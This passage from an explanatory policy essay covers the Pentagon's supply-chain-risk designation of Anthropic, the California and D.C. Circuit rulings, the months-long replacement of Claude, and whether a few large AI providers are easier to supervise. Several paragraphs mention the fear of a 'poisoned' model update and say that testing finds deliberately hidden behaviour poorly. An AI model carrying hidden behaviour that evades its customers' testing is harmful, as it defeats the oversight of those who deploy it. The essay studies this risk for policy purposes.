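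The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first of its kind for an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the changeover, and a memorandum of 5 March told the Pentagon's departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government still needed Anthropic during the phase-out, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Under DORA, a clause in a bank's contract would provide for such help.

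### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no hearing first, and had applied a law meant for saboteurs too broadly. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

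The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

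On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop Claude doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

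On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, but Judge Lin's ruling against the broader measures stands. Neither court has said that the Pentagon must buy from Anthropic.

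The judges disagreed partly about how much to defer to the military, but the case also shows the limits of what a customer can know about a model. Judge Lin gave weight to the fact that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Such tests are good at finding ordinary faults but much worse at finding behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden, so the fear of a tampered update has some basis. That fear applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models the Pentagon can't fully inspect either. The sensible response is more suppliers and better inspection, because banning one company leaves most of the risk in place.

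### How long the replacement took

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude, who described changing the model itself as simple. The work around it was expected to take far longer, because the military has to approve any replacement for classified use and staff would have to learn the new model's mistakes. In March a government contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Some Pentagon staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel.

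The forecast was too pessimistic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, and that Maven had moved "months ago". By early October the Pentagon had stopped using the tools altogether, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026). Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though both he and Michael had reason to say it had gone well.

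The whole process took a little over seven months from the order of 27 February, but this is an imperfect measure of switching time because some of the delay was deliberate. Reuters found some Pentagon staff "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Security approval also makes the Pentagon slower to switch than most customers. On the other hand, few customers could match its budget or have as many suppliers eager to replace Claude. Claude was also working more like a chatbot than an independent agent on the classified networks, according to Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, so there was less to move than there might be in a few years.

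The Pentagon also replaced only the model. It kept Maven, along with its data, connections and users' habits, and Palantir did much of the work of fitting a new model into it. This fits the evidence from cloud and office software that the layer holding the data is harder to replace than the model. The Pentagon has not had to remove Palantir, so how long that would take is unknown. Civilian agencies that had built less on Claude could switch it off within days, and the Treasury had done so by the end of the first week of March.

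Michael later said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon now uses several, but despite its large budget it had let itself depend on one supplier, and it began to diversify in earnest only after the dispute.

The dispute also shows that a government can hurt a provider's business well beyond its own purchases. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. This is the company's own estimate, but even a fraction of that loss would make another developer hesitate before insisting on a limit the government disliked.

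The usual argument for easier switching is that providers are more careful when customers can leave. Here the customer, the Pentagon, used the threat of leaving to demand fewer safety limits. Scientific American reports that OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and added limits on surveillance after a public backlash. Whether the power to leave makes AI safer therefore depends on what the customer wants. The public got some of the limits back by complaining to a supplier, rather than through any right of its own.

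### Are a few large providers easier to supervise?

A defender of concentration can reply that supervision is expensive and that small firms are harder to watch. Suppose an authority has 60 specialists. With three providers to supervise, it can assign 20 to each, enough to read internal test results, interview engineers and keep up with weekly changes. With 30 providers, it has two for each, and the weakest firm may go years without a serious visit. DORA follows the same logic, since authorities reach thousands of financial firms by overseeing nineteen suppliers.

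This is a good argument about information, as long as the authority can compel firms to disclose it. METR's experience shows that access to a single, fairly cooperative company can still leave the main question open. An authority that oversees many firms can also compare them, whereas with one provider it has only that provider's account of what is normal.

The argument is weaker on sanctions. An authority can suspend one of 30 providers and ask its customers to move, but suspending one that serves most of the country's hospitals would cause the simultaneous failure that supervision is meant to prevent. This would strengthen the provider's position in negotiations. The authority could still fine the company, but a fine takes time and leaves the faulty system running, and the company may recover part of the fine from customers who can't leave.

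Concentration also makes it easier for a government to misuse its authority. If three companies supply nearly all the AI in public services, a government that wants a safeguard dropped needs to persuade only three firms, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives the other two a reason to agree quickly.

An authority could keep some of the advantages of supervising few firms by borrowing from the banking rules. It could require large public bodies to identify which of their functions depend on an AI provider and to test a way of running them without it. The UK conduct rules that the CMA is considering for Microsoft could help with notice and explanations, but they would not prepare a hospital to leave. Preparing by giving a second assistant to 1,000 of the 10,000 staff in the earlier example would cost £240,000 a year. A written plan would cost much less but might fail when needed. An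 inexpensive way to test the plan is to switch off the main assistant in one department for a week and see which work stops.
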